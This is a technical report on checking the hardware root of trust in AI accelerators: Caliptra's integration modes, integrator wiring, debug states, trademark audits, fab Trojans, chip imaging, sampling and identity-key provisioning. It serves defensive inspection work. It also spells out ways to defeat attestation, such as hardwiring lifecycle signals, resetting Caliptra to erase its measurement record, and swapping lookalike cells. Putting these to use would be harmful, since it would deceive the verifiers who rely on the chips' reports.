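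In August 2026 the OpenTitan project started work with Sesame AI on Peppermint, a smaller integrated version. lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026) gives its intended uses as wearables and other small connected devices, so Peppermint is not evidence that OpenTitan is in any data-centre accelerator.

### Passive mode and subsystem mode

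A block inside the die may still have little control over the rest of the chip. Version 1 of Caliptra had a single mode, now called passive mode, and version 2 added subsystem mode.

In passive mode, the accelerator has its own boot ROM, which the vendor writes and can keep secret. This ROM starts at the same time as Caliptra's, and the two then interact roughly as follows.

1. The vendor's ROM passes Caliptra its firmware, and Caliptra's ROM checks, hashes and starts it.
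2. The vendor's ROM fetches the first piece of the accelerator's own firmware, hashes it, and sends the hash to Caliptra with a command called "stash measurement".
3. The vendor's ROM starts that firmware, which loads the next piece and sends its hash to Caliptra in turn.
4. When a verifier asks for a report, Caliptra signs the hashes it has received.

The vendor's code may also start some of its own firmware before Caliptra's. Caliptra's ROM can hold up to eight hashes of this early firmware, and an accelerator that exceeds the limit cannot use attestation until its next full restart.

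In this sequence, Caliptra relies on the vendor's ROM to send the hash of the accelerator's firmware rather than hashing the firmware itself. If the ROM loaded one version and sent the hash of another, Caliptra would sign the false hash, and the certificate chain would still be valid. Caliptra also keeps a restart counter for each component so that a verifier can reconstruct what has run since power-on. It updates the counter only when the accelerator's code reports a change, so the counter would miss any later change that the code didn't report.

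How much this matters depends on whom the endorser distrusts. The operator can't rewrite the vendor's ROM, so it would need the vendor's help or a bug in that ROM to falsify the hashes in the report. An inspectorate that mainly worries about the operator might therefore accept passive mode. A government that worries about the vendor would gain very little from it, because the vendor's closed code still controls which hashes go into the report.

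In subsystem mode, Caliptra does more and comes with an open lifecycle controller, an open fuse controller and the companion controller, a second small processor that the specification calls the Manufacturer Control Unit. Caliptra's ROM loads and checks Caliptra's own firmware, which then loads a signed manifest of hashes for the other firmware. Caliptra copies the companion controller's firmware into memory that the companion controller cannot yet reach, hashes the copy and compares the result with the manifest. If they match, Caliptra sets a "go" bit that lets the companion controller run the firmware. The companion controller then fetches the firmware for the rest of the accelerator and requests Caliptra's authorisation for each piece.

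Caliptra now computes the hashes itself, so the vendor's boot code can't simply send it a false hash. But the vendor can still weaken the arrangement in several ways.

The companion controller's own ROM runs before Caliptra does. It starts the fuse controller, releases Caliptra from reset and fills in some of Caliptra's settings. CHIPS Alliance publishes a reference version of this ROM in its development kit, but a vendor can adapt it, so the inspectorate has to see the version in the chip.

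The accelerator's other processors also have to wait for Caliptra to authorize them before they start. Caliptra signals this authorization on 128 output wires. A vendor can connect the wires so that a processor physically cannot start without the signal, or it can have the companion controller's firmware read the signal and start the processor accordingly. An inspectorate should require the direct connection, because firmware can start a processor that Caliptra has not authorized.

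The ROM flaw CVE-2026-11835 is rated medium, but it is more worrying here because an attacker needs control of the companion controller's firmware to exploit it, and in subsystem mode that firmware normally comes from the vendor. Bryan Kelly of Microsoft told SemiAnalysis that Caliptra would run no proprietary firmware. That still holds for Caliptra's own processor, whose code the consortium governs, but the processor next to it now runs the vendor's code.

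When an accelerator combines several dies in one package, the specification allows either one security controller to serve all the dies or the main die to pass firmware to the others, each of which has its own Caliptra. The inspectorate needs to know which dies contain Caliptra and which circuit checks the firmware for those that don't.

### How much of the accelerator stays closed

Bryankel puts the complete Caliptra 2.1 subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates. About 62% of them are in the cryptographic circuits and the circuits that store and move keys, which leaves roughly 600,000 for the processors and interfaces. At the usual four transistors per gate, the whole subsystem has about 6.6 million transistors, not counting its memories, while the largest accelerators have more than 100 billion.

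Caliptra's share of the area is also small. Its quarter of a square millimetre would be 0.03% of an 800-square-millimetre die, about the largest size for a single accelerator die. The gate count and the area may not cover exactly the same circuits, but by either measure well over 99.9% of the accelerator remains closed.

An endorser of the chip's identity needs to see the accelerator's boot ROM, the circuits that load firmware, and whatever drives the wires into Caliptra. These make up a small part of the chip. The endorser doesn't need to see the circuits that multiply matrices, because they have no bearing on whether a report is accurate. A vendor could show a reviewer the relevant parts under a confidentiality agreement without revealing the design of its arithmetic units, but Caliptra's licence doesn't require it to.

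### What the integrator supplies

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* lists every wire that crosses the edge of the Caliptra block. Many carry ordinary data, but others carry information that Caliptra can't verify, such as whether the accelerator's debug ports are locked. The integrator also supplies the physical memories, including the one that holds the ROM code.

| What the integrator supplies or controls | How a wrong or dishonest choice defeats Caliptra | What could reveal it |
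|---|---|---|
| Fuses | Other firmware can read the device secret, or Caliptra receives false settings | The fuse circuitry; the settings hash in the AliasFMC certificate |
| Random-number source | Somebody can predict secrets that should be random | The circuit diagram; samples of the raw noise |
| Clock and supply voltage | The accelerator's firmware can disturb them and cause errors in Caliptra | The clock and power design; extreme settings on a sample chip |
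| Reset | Caliptra restarts alone and loses its record of what has run | The reset wiring; attempts to restart only Caliptra |
| Memories and ROM | Another circuit changes code after the check, or the ROM holds different code | The memory wiring; examination of sample chips |
| Sender labels on the chip's internal bus | Untrusted code can pose as code that may send commands | The circuits that assign the labels; forged commands on a sample |
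| Debug and test access | A tester can read keys out of a working chip | The finished circuit; attempts on a sample |
| Lifecycle state | An unlocked chip produces reports that describe it as locked | Reports from a sample that the vendor has unlocked |
| Straps | Caliptra reads fuses or debug keys from the wrong address | Strap values read from a sample in debug mode |

A strap is an input that the integrator sets, often by wiring it permanently high or low. In subsystem mode, the straps include the address of the fuse controller and the location of the hashes of the keys that can authorise debugging. If ordinary firmware could write to that location, an attacker could insert the hash of their own key. Strap values are among the easier things to check, because Caliptra's debug port gives access to many of them.

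More subtly, a reset can erase the record of altered firmware. Suppose altered firmware is running on an accelerator in passive mode, and Caliptra has already recorded its hash. If the firmware can switch off the "power good" signal to Caliptra alone, Caliptra restarts with an empty record while the altered firmware keeps running. The firmware then sends Caliptra the hashes of approved versions, and the next report doesn't show the alteration.

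An integrator could create this weakness by accident. If a vendor needs to avoid rebooting the whole chip after a fatal error in Caliptra, the specification advises providing a way to restart Caliptra by itself. The restart meant here is a warm reset, which keeps the existing keys and firmware in place. An integrator who connected the full reset instead would introduce the weakness.

In passive mode, the weak point with fuses is that their contents must be copied into Caliptra's registers at each start, possibly by the vendor's closed ROM. If that ROM copied in the wrong vendor key, Caliptra could accept firmware from someone other than the vendor. For a chip to be certified under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, CHIPS Alliance requires a fixed circuit to copy the device secret and the hash of the vendor's keys. An inspectorate could require the same circuit even if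 the vendor does not want certification.

A verifier can catch some false settings without opening the chip. The AliasFMC certificate contains a single hash over nine values, including the lifecycle state, the debug lock and the hashes of the vendor's and owner's keys. The verifier can compute the hash it expects and compare it with the one in the certificate. This will reveal a substituted vendor key, but not whether the main firmware can read the device secret. Caliptra stores that secret in scrambled form, but the integrator also chooses the scrambling key.

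Random numbers are the hardest item to check from outside. In passive mode, an integrator may supply Caliptra with numbers from its own generator, though CHIPS Alliance discourages this in production chips. Subsystem mode requires Caliptra's internal generator, but the raw noise still arrives over four wires from a circuit that the integrator provides. Health tests can detect a noise source that is stuck or badly biased, but not a circuit that computes a random-looking sequence from a number the vendor knows, because a good sequence of this kind passes every practical statistical test. An endorser that suspects the vendor therefore has to inspect the noise circuit.

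Some integrators will buy the noise source from a specialist. *From Specification to Silicon*, a Design & Reuse article by eMemory, which sells a combined noise source and secure memory for Caliptra chips, argues that in-house noise sources are often unstable and that an electron microscope can reveal the contents of ordinary fuses. eMemory has a commercial interest in these claims, but CHIPS Alliance is also concerned about fuses and wants ones that an attacker can't read without wrecking the chip. A bought-in block may well be better than an in-house one, but the open root of trust then gets its randomness from yet another company's closed design.

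An inspector can use formal verification on the digital connections too. Given the RTL around Caliptra, a program can prove that a certain input always comes from a certain source, whatever else the chip is doing. There are few enough wires to make this practical. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Integration Specification* sets out integration requirements and tests for the fuse controller, so the inspectorate can ask the vendor for its results from those tests.

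An outside endorser shouldn't assume that the open design guards against a dishonest integrator. To protect the most valuable secrets, Caliptra's threat model assumes that an attacker controls all the changeable code on the chip. For the input that carries the security state, however, the threat it lists is glitching, an electrical disturbance from outside. It assumes that the integrator has connected that input honestly.

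### Debug access and lifecycle states

Chip makers need access to the inside of their chips to test and repair them. A debug port, usually a standard type called JTAG, lets an engineer stop a processor and read its memory. Scan testing links the chip's registers into long chains so a tester can shift their contents out. Either could expose keys in a working chip, so the chip passes through lifecycle states that open or close this access.

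*Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, describes the lifecycle states for subsystem mode. The lifecycle controller, based on OpenTitan's, stores the current state in fuses as a counter that can only go up. Some state changes also need a secret token or a signature. The table shows the main states, with an asterisk marking access that the integrator can configure.

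| State | Debug ports open, besides the lifecycle controller's own | Scan testing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw (new from the fab) | none | none |
| Test unlocked | chip-level port*, companion controller, Caliptra | Caliptra subsystem and the rest of the chip |
| Manufacturing | chip-level port* | none |
| Production | none | none |
| Production, debug unlocked | chip-level port*, companion controller, Caliptra | the rest of the chip* |
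| Returned for fault analysis | chip-level port*, companion controller, Caliptra | Caliptra subsystem and the rest of the chip |
| Scrap | none | none |

The 10,000 accelerators should all be in the production state. This closes the open subsystem's debug ports, but the rest of the accelerator has its own. CHIPS Alliance lets the vendor decide how the subsystem's debug levels translate into debug policy for the whole chip. An engineer might therefore be able to read the memory of one accelerator but not another, even if both contain the same lifecycle controller in the same state. The endorser needs to see how the vendor has translated the levels.

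In passive mode, the accelerator sends its state to Caliptra over three wires. One carries the debug lock and the other two carry the lifecycle stage. All three are high on a locked production chip. If a vendor wired them permanently high, it would get certificates for a locked production chip regardless of the accelerator's true state.

An inspectorate can test for this by asking the vendor to unlock one sample for debugging and restart it. If the vendor has wired Caliptra properly, Caliptra clears its secrets when the state changes to debug, so the sample should no longer be able to use its normal identity. Any new AliasFMC certificate should carry the debug flag. If the sample keeps signing clean reports, something is wrong. The test will find mistakes and crude deception, but not a hidden way of opening the accelerator that doesn't involve the three wires. To find that, the inspectorate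 has to check the wiring itself.

Scan testing involves two signals. One indicates to Caliptra that a test is about to start, so that it can erase its keys. The other links the registers into chains. An integrator that could turn on the second signal without the first could shift live keys out of the chip. Engineers usually add scan chains with automatic tools after finishing the RTL, so the chains may be missing from both the published source and the vendor's own RTL. A reviewer therefore has to examine the netlist, the list of gates and connections that the tools produce.

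### The Caliptra trademark as a check on the integrator

Keysight's *Caliptra™️Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness* explains that a manufacturer must complete the Caliptra project's own trademark audit before claiming that a product uses Caliptra. In practice, many manufacturers combine this audit with a S.A.F.E. review. Tetrel's *Open Compute Project* page offers such audits to vendors that want to put Caliptra in their products and use the name. Both companies have a commercial interest in the scheme, but the requirement they describe is real.

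The trademark policy, audit process and checklist are public. For subsystem mode, CHIPS Alliance requires the vendor to take the main hardware blocks "as is without change". These include the Caliptra core, the lifecycle and fuse controllers and the companion controller. Thales quotes another checklist requirement, that the certificates for the chip's permanent identity follow specified formats and cryptographic standards.

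If the audit is sound, the rule against changes means that a chip that carries the name has the open hardware in it, rather than an altered copy or a secret imitation. But CHIPS Alliance also lets the integrator add its own clock circuits, firewalls and address translation around the unchanged blocks, and remap the debug levels. A vendor could therefore leave the open RTL unchanged and still connect it badly. The inspectorate can read the checklist to see which of these connections an auditor has to examine, and can ask for evidence about the others.

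A committee of the four founding companies licenses the trademark, and any of them may want it for its own chips. The vendor is also the auditor's customer. The audit still has value because Google and Microsoft also buy chips from other companies, and SemiAnalysis expected them to require Caliptra from their suppliers. They therefore have a strong interest in knowing when a supplier has connected it wrongly. A foreign government that distrusts all four companies would have less reason to be reassured.

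Outsiders learn little from the mark alone, since it doesn't show which connections the auditor traced or which weaknesses remained. If the vendor combined the audit with a S.A.F.E. review and agreed to publish, there will be a short report, and the inspectorate should check what it covers. For example, NCC Group points to a public short report on Caliptra's ROM and firmware, but that report covers the open design, not any accelerator that contains it.

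OpenTitan has a similar arrangement but has published fewer details. lowRISC owns the trademark, and only project members may use it. The project agrees on the conditions with each member individually and verifies that they are met. It says it will publish general guidance as more companies make chips.

A vendor can avoid either check by not using the name, because the copyright licences don't depend on it. An endorser could respond by refusing to vouch for any chip without the mark. It would be stronger to add the items in the table of integrator's duties to Caliptra's public checklist and have an auditor the endorser chooses check the design against both, under a confidentiality agreement. A large buyer could write this into a purchase contract, preferably before tape-out, while the vendor can still change a connection that the auditor objects to.

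## Checking that the factory made the published design

An auditor who has examined the vendor's RTL, including the connections around Caliptra, knows what the vendor meant to build. But the fab that made the 10,000 accelerators worked from a drawing that the vendor's engineers produced from the RTL using several software tools. The inspectorate therefore has to check whether the drawing matches the RTL and whether the silicon matches the drawing.

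### From source code to a packaged chip

RTL describes what a circuit does on each clock cycle, but not where its parts go on the chip. A synthesis program translates it into a netlist, whose gates come from a library of standard cells, small ready-made circuits such as inverters that are designed for one fab's manufacturing process. Another program arranges the cells in rows and draws the wires between them. The result is the layout, a file that gives every shape on every layer of the chip. The fab or a specialist company then makes masks, the plates through which light prints each layer onto a silicon wafer. After manufacture, someone tests the chips, cuts them apart and packages them.

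| Stage | Who does the work | What outsiders normally cannot see | How a change could get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTL to netlist | The vendor's engineers | The cell library and the netlist | An employee or a corrupted design tool alters gates |
| Netlist to layout | The vendor or a contractor | The layout, and the insides of bought-in memory and analog blocks | Somebody edits the layout, or a bought-in block contains something extra |
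| Layout to masks | The fab or a mask maker | The mask patterns | Somebody alters the file in transit or on the fab's servers |
| Masks to wafers | The fab | The process recipe | Somebody changes a processing step, or uses other masks for some wafers |
| Test and packaging | The fab or an assembly company | The test programs | Somebody swaps chips, or copies secrets that the tester injects |

Publishing the RTL does not disclose any of the files in the third column. CHIPS Alliance explicitly excludes the fab's own blocks, analog blocks, physical design countermeasures, and post-manufacture testing from Caliptra's scope. A vendor can't publish most of this material, because fabs share their libraries and process details only under confidentiality agreements.

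The vendor's part of the path is still fairly easy to check. An equivalence checker can prove that a netlist computes the same function as the RTL, and another standard tool extracts the circuit from the layout and compares it with the netlist. Vendors already run both tools to catch their own mistakes. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could repeat the runs, starting from its own downloaded copy of Caliptra, and keep a hash of the checked layout. With a closed root of trust, the auditor would also have to get the RTL from the vendor.

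Equivalence checkers generally don't examine the insides of memories and analog blocks. They also compare only function, and some of a root of trust's defences do nothing in normal operation. Unless engineers configure it not to, a synthesis program may delete a duplicate check as redundant, or replace the spaced bit patterns of a protected state with more compact ones. The equivalence checker can accept the result, because the circuit still behaves identically until somebody disturbs it with a voltage spike. The auditor therefore has to check separately that the defences are still in the netlist.

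### Changes that leave little to see

The inspectorate has to consider how the fab could change the layout after the vendor sends it. Researchers call a malicious change to a circuit a hardware Trojan and have shown that it can be very hard to see.

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker et al., 2013) showed that a fab could alter a circuit's behaviour by changing only its dopants, the trace atoms that give each part of a transistor its electrical properties. The wires and transistors stay in place, so an ordinary image of the chip still matches the layout. In one example, an attacker could predict the output of a modified random-number generator that still passed its tests. For *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016), Yang and colleagues added a dormant analog circuit about the size of a single logic gate to a processor, had the chip manufactured, and used the circuit to take control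 of the processor. Normal programs and tests were very unlikely to trigger the circuit.

Measuring a chip's power use or timing doesn't help much with changes this small. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the usual detection limit at Trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the original design. In an accelerator with 100 billion transistors, even four orders of magnitude smaller is about 10 million transistors, which is more than the whole Caliptra subsystem contains. If a tester could somehow measure that subsystem by itself, the limit would be around 660 transistors, or 165 gates. Self-test circuits built into the chip have a different weakness, because a fab that can alter the chip can alter them too.

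### Comparing a chip with its layout

The inspectorate can also open some chips and look. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) provides the best public evidence on how well this works. The experiment used four chips from different process nodes, which are generations of manufacturing technology named after a nominal size in nanometres. Nobody can add a Trojan to a finished chip of this kind, so one group secretly altered the design files instead. When the other group compared each chip with its altered file, the chip appeared to contain four logic cells where the file had only blank filler, and six cells of the wrong type.

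The second group milled and etched away the back of each chip until the cells were visible, then photographed them with a scanning electron microscope. Software stitched the images together, lined them up with the layout and checked the cells one by one. Where the layout showed filler, the software looked for vias, the small metal plugs that connect one layer to the next, because filler has none. It compared each remaining cell with a reference image of the cell type shown in the layout.

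| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

Finding 37 changes among 3.4 million cells is impressive, and a person can look through 360 false alarms in about a day. Caliptra's full subsystem has roughly as many gates as the 28 nm chip had cells, so checking it might produce a similar number of false alarms. Some of the errors came from dirt, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells at 28 nm. The researchers expected better results with a clean room and a microscope designed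 for chips.

The experiment assumed that the layout had not been tampered with, so a match would show only that the fab made what the vendor sent. The inspectorate has to rely on the auditor's earlier comparison of the layout with the RTL to show that the layout matches the published design. The inspectorate also needs access to the layout. Without it, the inspectorate could still compare chips with one another, which might reveal a chip that differs from the rest but not a change that they all share.

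In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images to find out whether the misses at 28 nm came from poor pictures or from the cells themselves. They reduced each type of cell to the positions of its vias, combining up to 50 copies to remove noise, and calculated how closely each pair of types matched. This method found all 24 replaced cells. False alarms about replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nm and from 136 to 30 at 90 nm, but rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm. At 65 nm, the method mistook bright spots for vias and raised more than 5,000 false alarms.

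The perfect score is only partly reassuring, because the 2023 experiment altered cells at random, while an attacker would pick cells that look alike. In each of the four libraries, Dorschel and colleagues found cells that do different things but are almost indistinguishable from the back. Five pairs in the 28 nm library had via patterns that matched completely under their measure. Often, one cell in a pair outputs the opposite of the other. To demonstrate the risk, the researchers swapped a few such cells in a layout of Ibex, the open processor core that OpenTitan uses. The altered core, which they did not manufacture, lets any program do things that only privileged code should be able to do.

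Better images of the same kind won't distinguish cells whose visible features are the same. Microscope techniques that reveal dopants could distinguish some of the pairs, but they are expensive to apply across a whole chip. It's much cheaper for the vendor to avoid the lookalikes. When Dorschel and colleagues barred nine types of cell from their 28 nm design, its area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but it would no longer resemble any cell that belonged there. The vendor has to exclude these cells before it produces the layout, so an endorser would need to ask for this before then.

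All of this applies only to an attacker who swaps cells from the fab's own library. Dorschel and colleagues say that "no practical defenses are feasible" against a fab that can change anything.

### Chips with smaller features

The 28 nm node dates from around 2011, and current accelerators use nodes several generations newer. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink, though they had only one 28 nm library as evidence.

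Imaging a whole accelerator would also take too long. At the speed of the 2023 experiment on the 28 nm chip, a microscope would need about nine hours to image Caliptra, which occupies a quarter of a square millimetre, and more than three years to image an 800-square-millimetre accelerator. Chips with smaller features would take longer because they need sharper images. An inspectorate would therefore have to concentrate on the root of trust and the circuits that feed it, and leave the rest unexamined.

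X-rays can show much smaller features in three dimensions. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes images of a modern commercial chip with a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to show individual transistors. But the researchers had to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres across, and the X-rays came from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. According to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), collecting the data took 40 hours, though an upgrade of the synchrotron could in theory reduce that to one.

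Covering a quarter of a square millimetre would take more than 12,000 specks of that size. Imaging them continuously would take about 58 years at 40 hours each, or a year and a half at one hour each. The institute also used a related X-ray technique, which doesn't require cutting out a speck, on a 16 nm chip at a resolution of about 19 nanometres. A year later, *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, said that such methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. The team is working on faster ways to collect the data.

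### Infrared inspection and the Baochip-1x

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so the inspectorate cannot use it on an accelerator that will stay in use. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware designer, developed a non-destructive method called IRIS (Infra-Red, In Situ). Silicon lets some infrared light through, so IRIS can photograph a chip's circuits through its back while the chip remains on its circuit board. It uses light with a wavelength of about 1,050 nanometres and a slightly modified digital camera (Huang, 2023).

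The camera can resolve details down to about one micrometre. Advanced chips have more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, by the Paul Scherrer Institute's figure, so a square micrometre holds more than 100 of them. IRIS can detect a sizeable block of extra circuitry, but not a swapped cell or a change in dopants. It is useful alongside self-tests because a self-test exercises the circuits that should be there, while the photograph rules out a large hidden circuit that could intercept the test and supply the right answers. Laboratory equipment can resolve finer details. APS Physics describes a near-infrared microscope that resolved 100-nanometre features buried in silicon, although current accelerators have details well below that size.

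IRIS also needs a clear view of the back of the chip. In an accelerator, that side usually faces the heat sink, which an inspector would have to remove, perhaps along with a metal lid. Intel's 18A process runs power wires across the back of the chip, and metal blocks infrared light.

Huang has since helped to produce the Baochip-1x, a chip designed with this kind of inspection in mind. It is a small security processor, about 4 millimetres on a side, that TSMC makes in a 22 nm process. Its package leaves the silicon visible to infrared. Vedhathiri reports in *DEFCON 34's Badge Had a Hackable Open-Source Chip* that the electronic badge for the 2026 DEF CON security conference was built around it.

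Huang's bunniestudios blog post *Baochip-1x* says that the source of everything that can "compute" on data is public. The clock generator, the voltage regulators, the input and output pads, the electrical part of the USB port and the circuits that connect the blocks to one another remain closed. Huang compares these parts to wires, because whatever goes in should come out unchanged. Inspectors can test whether it does, but Huang concedes that these tests can't completely rule out a back door.

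The Baochip also contains a proprietary Arm processor, and a buyer has to be satisfied that it really is switched off. Crossbar, which designed most of the chip, wanted the Arm processor for its own version, and both products use the same masks. Huang put an open processor into some unused space. The design also relies on TSMC's confidential process files. An earlier post on bunniestudios said that the planned chip would not be "open-to-the-transistors", and Huang now estimates that a fully open and commercially competitive alternative could be more than a decade away.

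bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) shows what the inspection achieves in practice. Suppose an attacker hides a few kilobytes of memory in the chip, which respond only to a secret sequence of commands. Software can't find them by searching, and they are too small to affect the chip's size or power use noticeably. But memory comes in large, regular blocks with supporting circuits around them, and the infrared images show every block. Their number agrees with the source code. The images also show how many columns each block has, but not the individual rows. Huang therefore can't exclude a fab that has squeezed an extra row into a block, which might be enough to hold a copy of a key. An attacker would still need to hide the logic that uses the extra row, and an electron microscope could follow up any suspicious block.

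This result is worthwhile for the inspectorate, but it comes from a 22 nm chip whose designers want outsiders to inspect it. An accelerator has far more memory and smaller features, and its vendor may not want it inspected.

### How many accelerators to destroy

Infrared inspection could in principle cover every chip, but an inspectorate that wants to check individual cells has to destroy a sample. The size of the sample depends on how many of the accelerators an attacker has altered. If *K* of *N* chips are altered and the inspectorate picks *n* at random, then for small samples

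```
P(sample includes an altered chip) ≈ 1 − (1 − K/N)^n
```

If 100 of 10,000 chips are altered, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. If only one chip is altered, the chance equals the fraction of chips sampled, so the inspectorate would have to destroy 9,500 accelerators to reach 95%. If the attacker altered the masks, every chip has the change, and a sample of one is enough.

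The inspectorate then has to multiply by the chance that imaging reveals the change. One half is a reasonable figure to try, because imaging detected half of the replaced cells at 28 nm in the 2023 experiment. Imaging another altered chip may reveal a change that dust or noise hid on the first, but it won't help if the change involves cells that look identical.

| Altered chips | Chips destroyed | Chance of detection if half of all kinds of change are invisible on every chip | Chance of detection if imaging misses each altered chip half the time, at random |
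|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 10,000 | 300 | 48% | 78% |
| 1 of 10,000 | 9,500 | 48% | 48% |
| All, through the masks | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| All, through the masks | 5 | 50% | 97% |

If the misses are random, the inspectorate could get back to 95% in the first case by destroying about 600 chips. No sample is large enough to catch invisible changes, which is another reason to keep lookalike cells out of the design.

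The three cases aren't equally likely. A fab makes every chip of a given design with the same masks, so a saboteur there who wanted to alter only a few would need a second set of masks or would have to modify chips individually. Both are expensive and hard to hide from colleagues. A saboteur at a fab would most naturally change the masks, and this is the case that the smallest sample can reveal. An attack on a few chips is more likely to happen later, when the operator or somebody in packaging or transport replaces genuine chips with others. Sampling is a poor defence against this, and the inspectorate would do better to record each chip's identity key while the chip is still in a place the inspectorate trusts.

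If an accelerator costs $30,000, even the sample of 300 would require the inspectorate to destroy $9 million worth of hardware. At nine hours per chip for the Caliptra block, a single microscope would run for almost four months. A handful of chips is much more realistic, and they don't have to work if the purpose is to check the masks. The inspectorate could use accelerators that have failed in service, provided that it can tell they came from the same masks. It would also have to pick them itself, because an operator with something to hide would offer harmless ones.

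### Other ways to constrain the fab

Some defences make a layout harder to alter. A vendor can fill the empty space where extra circuits might go, or pack the wires around sensitive cells so tightly that those cells are hard to connect to. This takes skilled work. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, hardened sample layouts while three specialists kept trying to insert Trojans.

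*TroLLoc* (2024) combines such hardening with logic locking, which adds gates so that the circuit works properly only after a secret key is loaded. The fab doesn't have the key, so it can't be sure what the circuit does. Logic locking protects Caliptra or OpenTitan somewhat less than a closed design, because the fab can download the source and work out what the circuit is supposed to do. But a fab that holds the whole layout could reconstruct much of a closed design too.

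Split manufacture also relies on withholding part of the design from the fab. One fab makes the transistors and the lowest wires, and another, which the endorser trusts more, adds the upper wires. The first fab never receives the complete circuit, so it has difficulty deciding what to change. Here too, an open design helps it guess the rest. The second fab has to align its layers precisely with another company's wafers, and very few fabs could do that for a leading-edge chip.

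A vendor could instead have two separate fabs each make the complete accelerator, so that the two versions can be compared. The layouts would differ because each fab has its own cell library, so the inspectorate couldn't compare images of the chips. It could check that both versions give the same outputs for the same inputs, but a Trojan with a rare trigger would probably not activate during the test. Designing a large chip twice is also very expensive.

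Governments that need chips for weapons have mostly relied on accreditation. The US Defense Department has a trusted-supplier programme that approves fabs and other suppliers based on their ownership, staff and security procedures. An inspectorate could borrow some of the same controls. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that vendors authenticate the layout they send, and that access to the files be strictly controlled and every change logged. The inspectorate could also use the hash the auditor kept to have the fab confirm that it received exactly the layout the auditor checked. These measures cost little, and they would stop an outsider or a single dishonest employee more reliably than they would stop the fab's management. Accreditation also does little to reassure rivals, since a government that distrusts the United States has little reason to rely on the Pentagon's approval of a fab.

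Nobody has published a demonstration of any of these checks on a leading-edge accelerator. The cell-by-cell comparisons go down only to 28 nm, the infrared work on the Baochip is at 22 nm, and the sharpest X-ray images cover only a tiny area. A vendor and an inspectorate could run a trial on just the Caliptra block of one current accelerator, since the block is small enough to be manageable. Until somebody does this, an endorser can't quantify its chance of finding a change.

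In the meantime, the endorser could ask for a root of trust that today's methods can inspect. Since one security controller may serve every die in a package, it could be put on a separate small die, made at 28 nm or 22 nm in a fab that the endorser accepts. The 28 nm chip in the 2023 experiment fitted 1.5 million cells into less than a square millimetre, so the logic would not need much room. The endorser could image a few of these dies cell by cell and photograph many more in infrared before they go into the package. This would give it good evidence about the part that holds the keys and signs the reports. But the controller would still depend on wires from the main die for information about what that die is running, and the main die would still come from a fab whose work nobody had checked.

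## Certifying a chip's identity key without relying only on the vendor

Even if the fab made the 10,000 accelerators exactly as the vendor designed them, the inspectorate can't recognise any of them over a network until it knows which keys belong to them. The vendor normally certifies this in the factory, where each chip gets its device secret and the vendor's provisioning CA signs the certificate for the chip's permanent identity, IDevID. Because Caliptra is open, anyone can study how a chip turns the secret into keys, but nobody can tell from the source code whether someone kept a copy of the secret or whether every certificate belongs to a real chip.

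### From device secret to certificate

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes how a vendor can do this for chips in subsystem mode. A tester, the machine that checks each chip after manufacture, performs most of the steps.

1. The tester checks the chip, moves it into the manufacturing state and burns in settings such as the hashes of the vendor's firmware keys.
2. The chip gets its 512-bit device secret, and the fuse controller locks those fuses against later changes.
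3. The tester asks for a certificate request. Caliptra's ROM derives the IDevID keys from the secret and puts the public keys into the request.
4. The tester sends the request to the provisioning CA, which keeps its signing key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer for storing and using keys. The module checks the request and signs the certificates.
5. The tester moves the chip into the production state.

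CHIPS Alliance recommends an isolated network for the module but otherwise leaves the vendor to secure the equipment. Vendors don't have to follow the guide to use the Caliptra trademark, so a chip could carry the name even if its vendor had been careless with the secrets. The inspectorate therefore has to ask how the vendor handled them.

According to CHIPS Alliance, the ROM performs the following calculation in step 3. KDF is the one-way step from DICE, HMAC is a hash that depends on a key as well as the data, and field entropy means the random bits an owner can add after delivery.

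```
S      = KDF( device secret, "idevid_cdi" )
IDevID = key pairs from KDF( S, "idevid_ecc_key" ) and KDF( S, "idevid_mldsa_key" )
L      = HMAC( HMAC( S, "ldevid_cdi" ), field entropy )
LDevID = key pairs from KDF( L, "ldevid_ecc_key" ) and KDF( L, "ldevid_mldsa_key" )
```

The words in quotation marks are fixed, public labels. The device secret is the only unknown in the first two lines, so anyone who learns it can compute the chip's IDevID private keys on a laptop.

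### Who could keep a copy of the secret

In subsystem mode, the ROM can take a 512-bit secret from Caliptra's internal random-number generator and write it directly to the fuse controller. The tester receives only a success or failure result. Alternatively, a machine outside the chip can generate the secret and inject it, as in version 1.0. Vendors that use passive mode still follow the version 1 procedure. If an outside endorser has inspected the noise source, it should prefer a secret generated on the chip, because no outside machine then needs to handle the secret.

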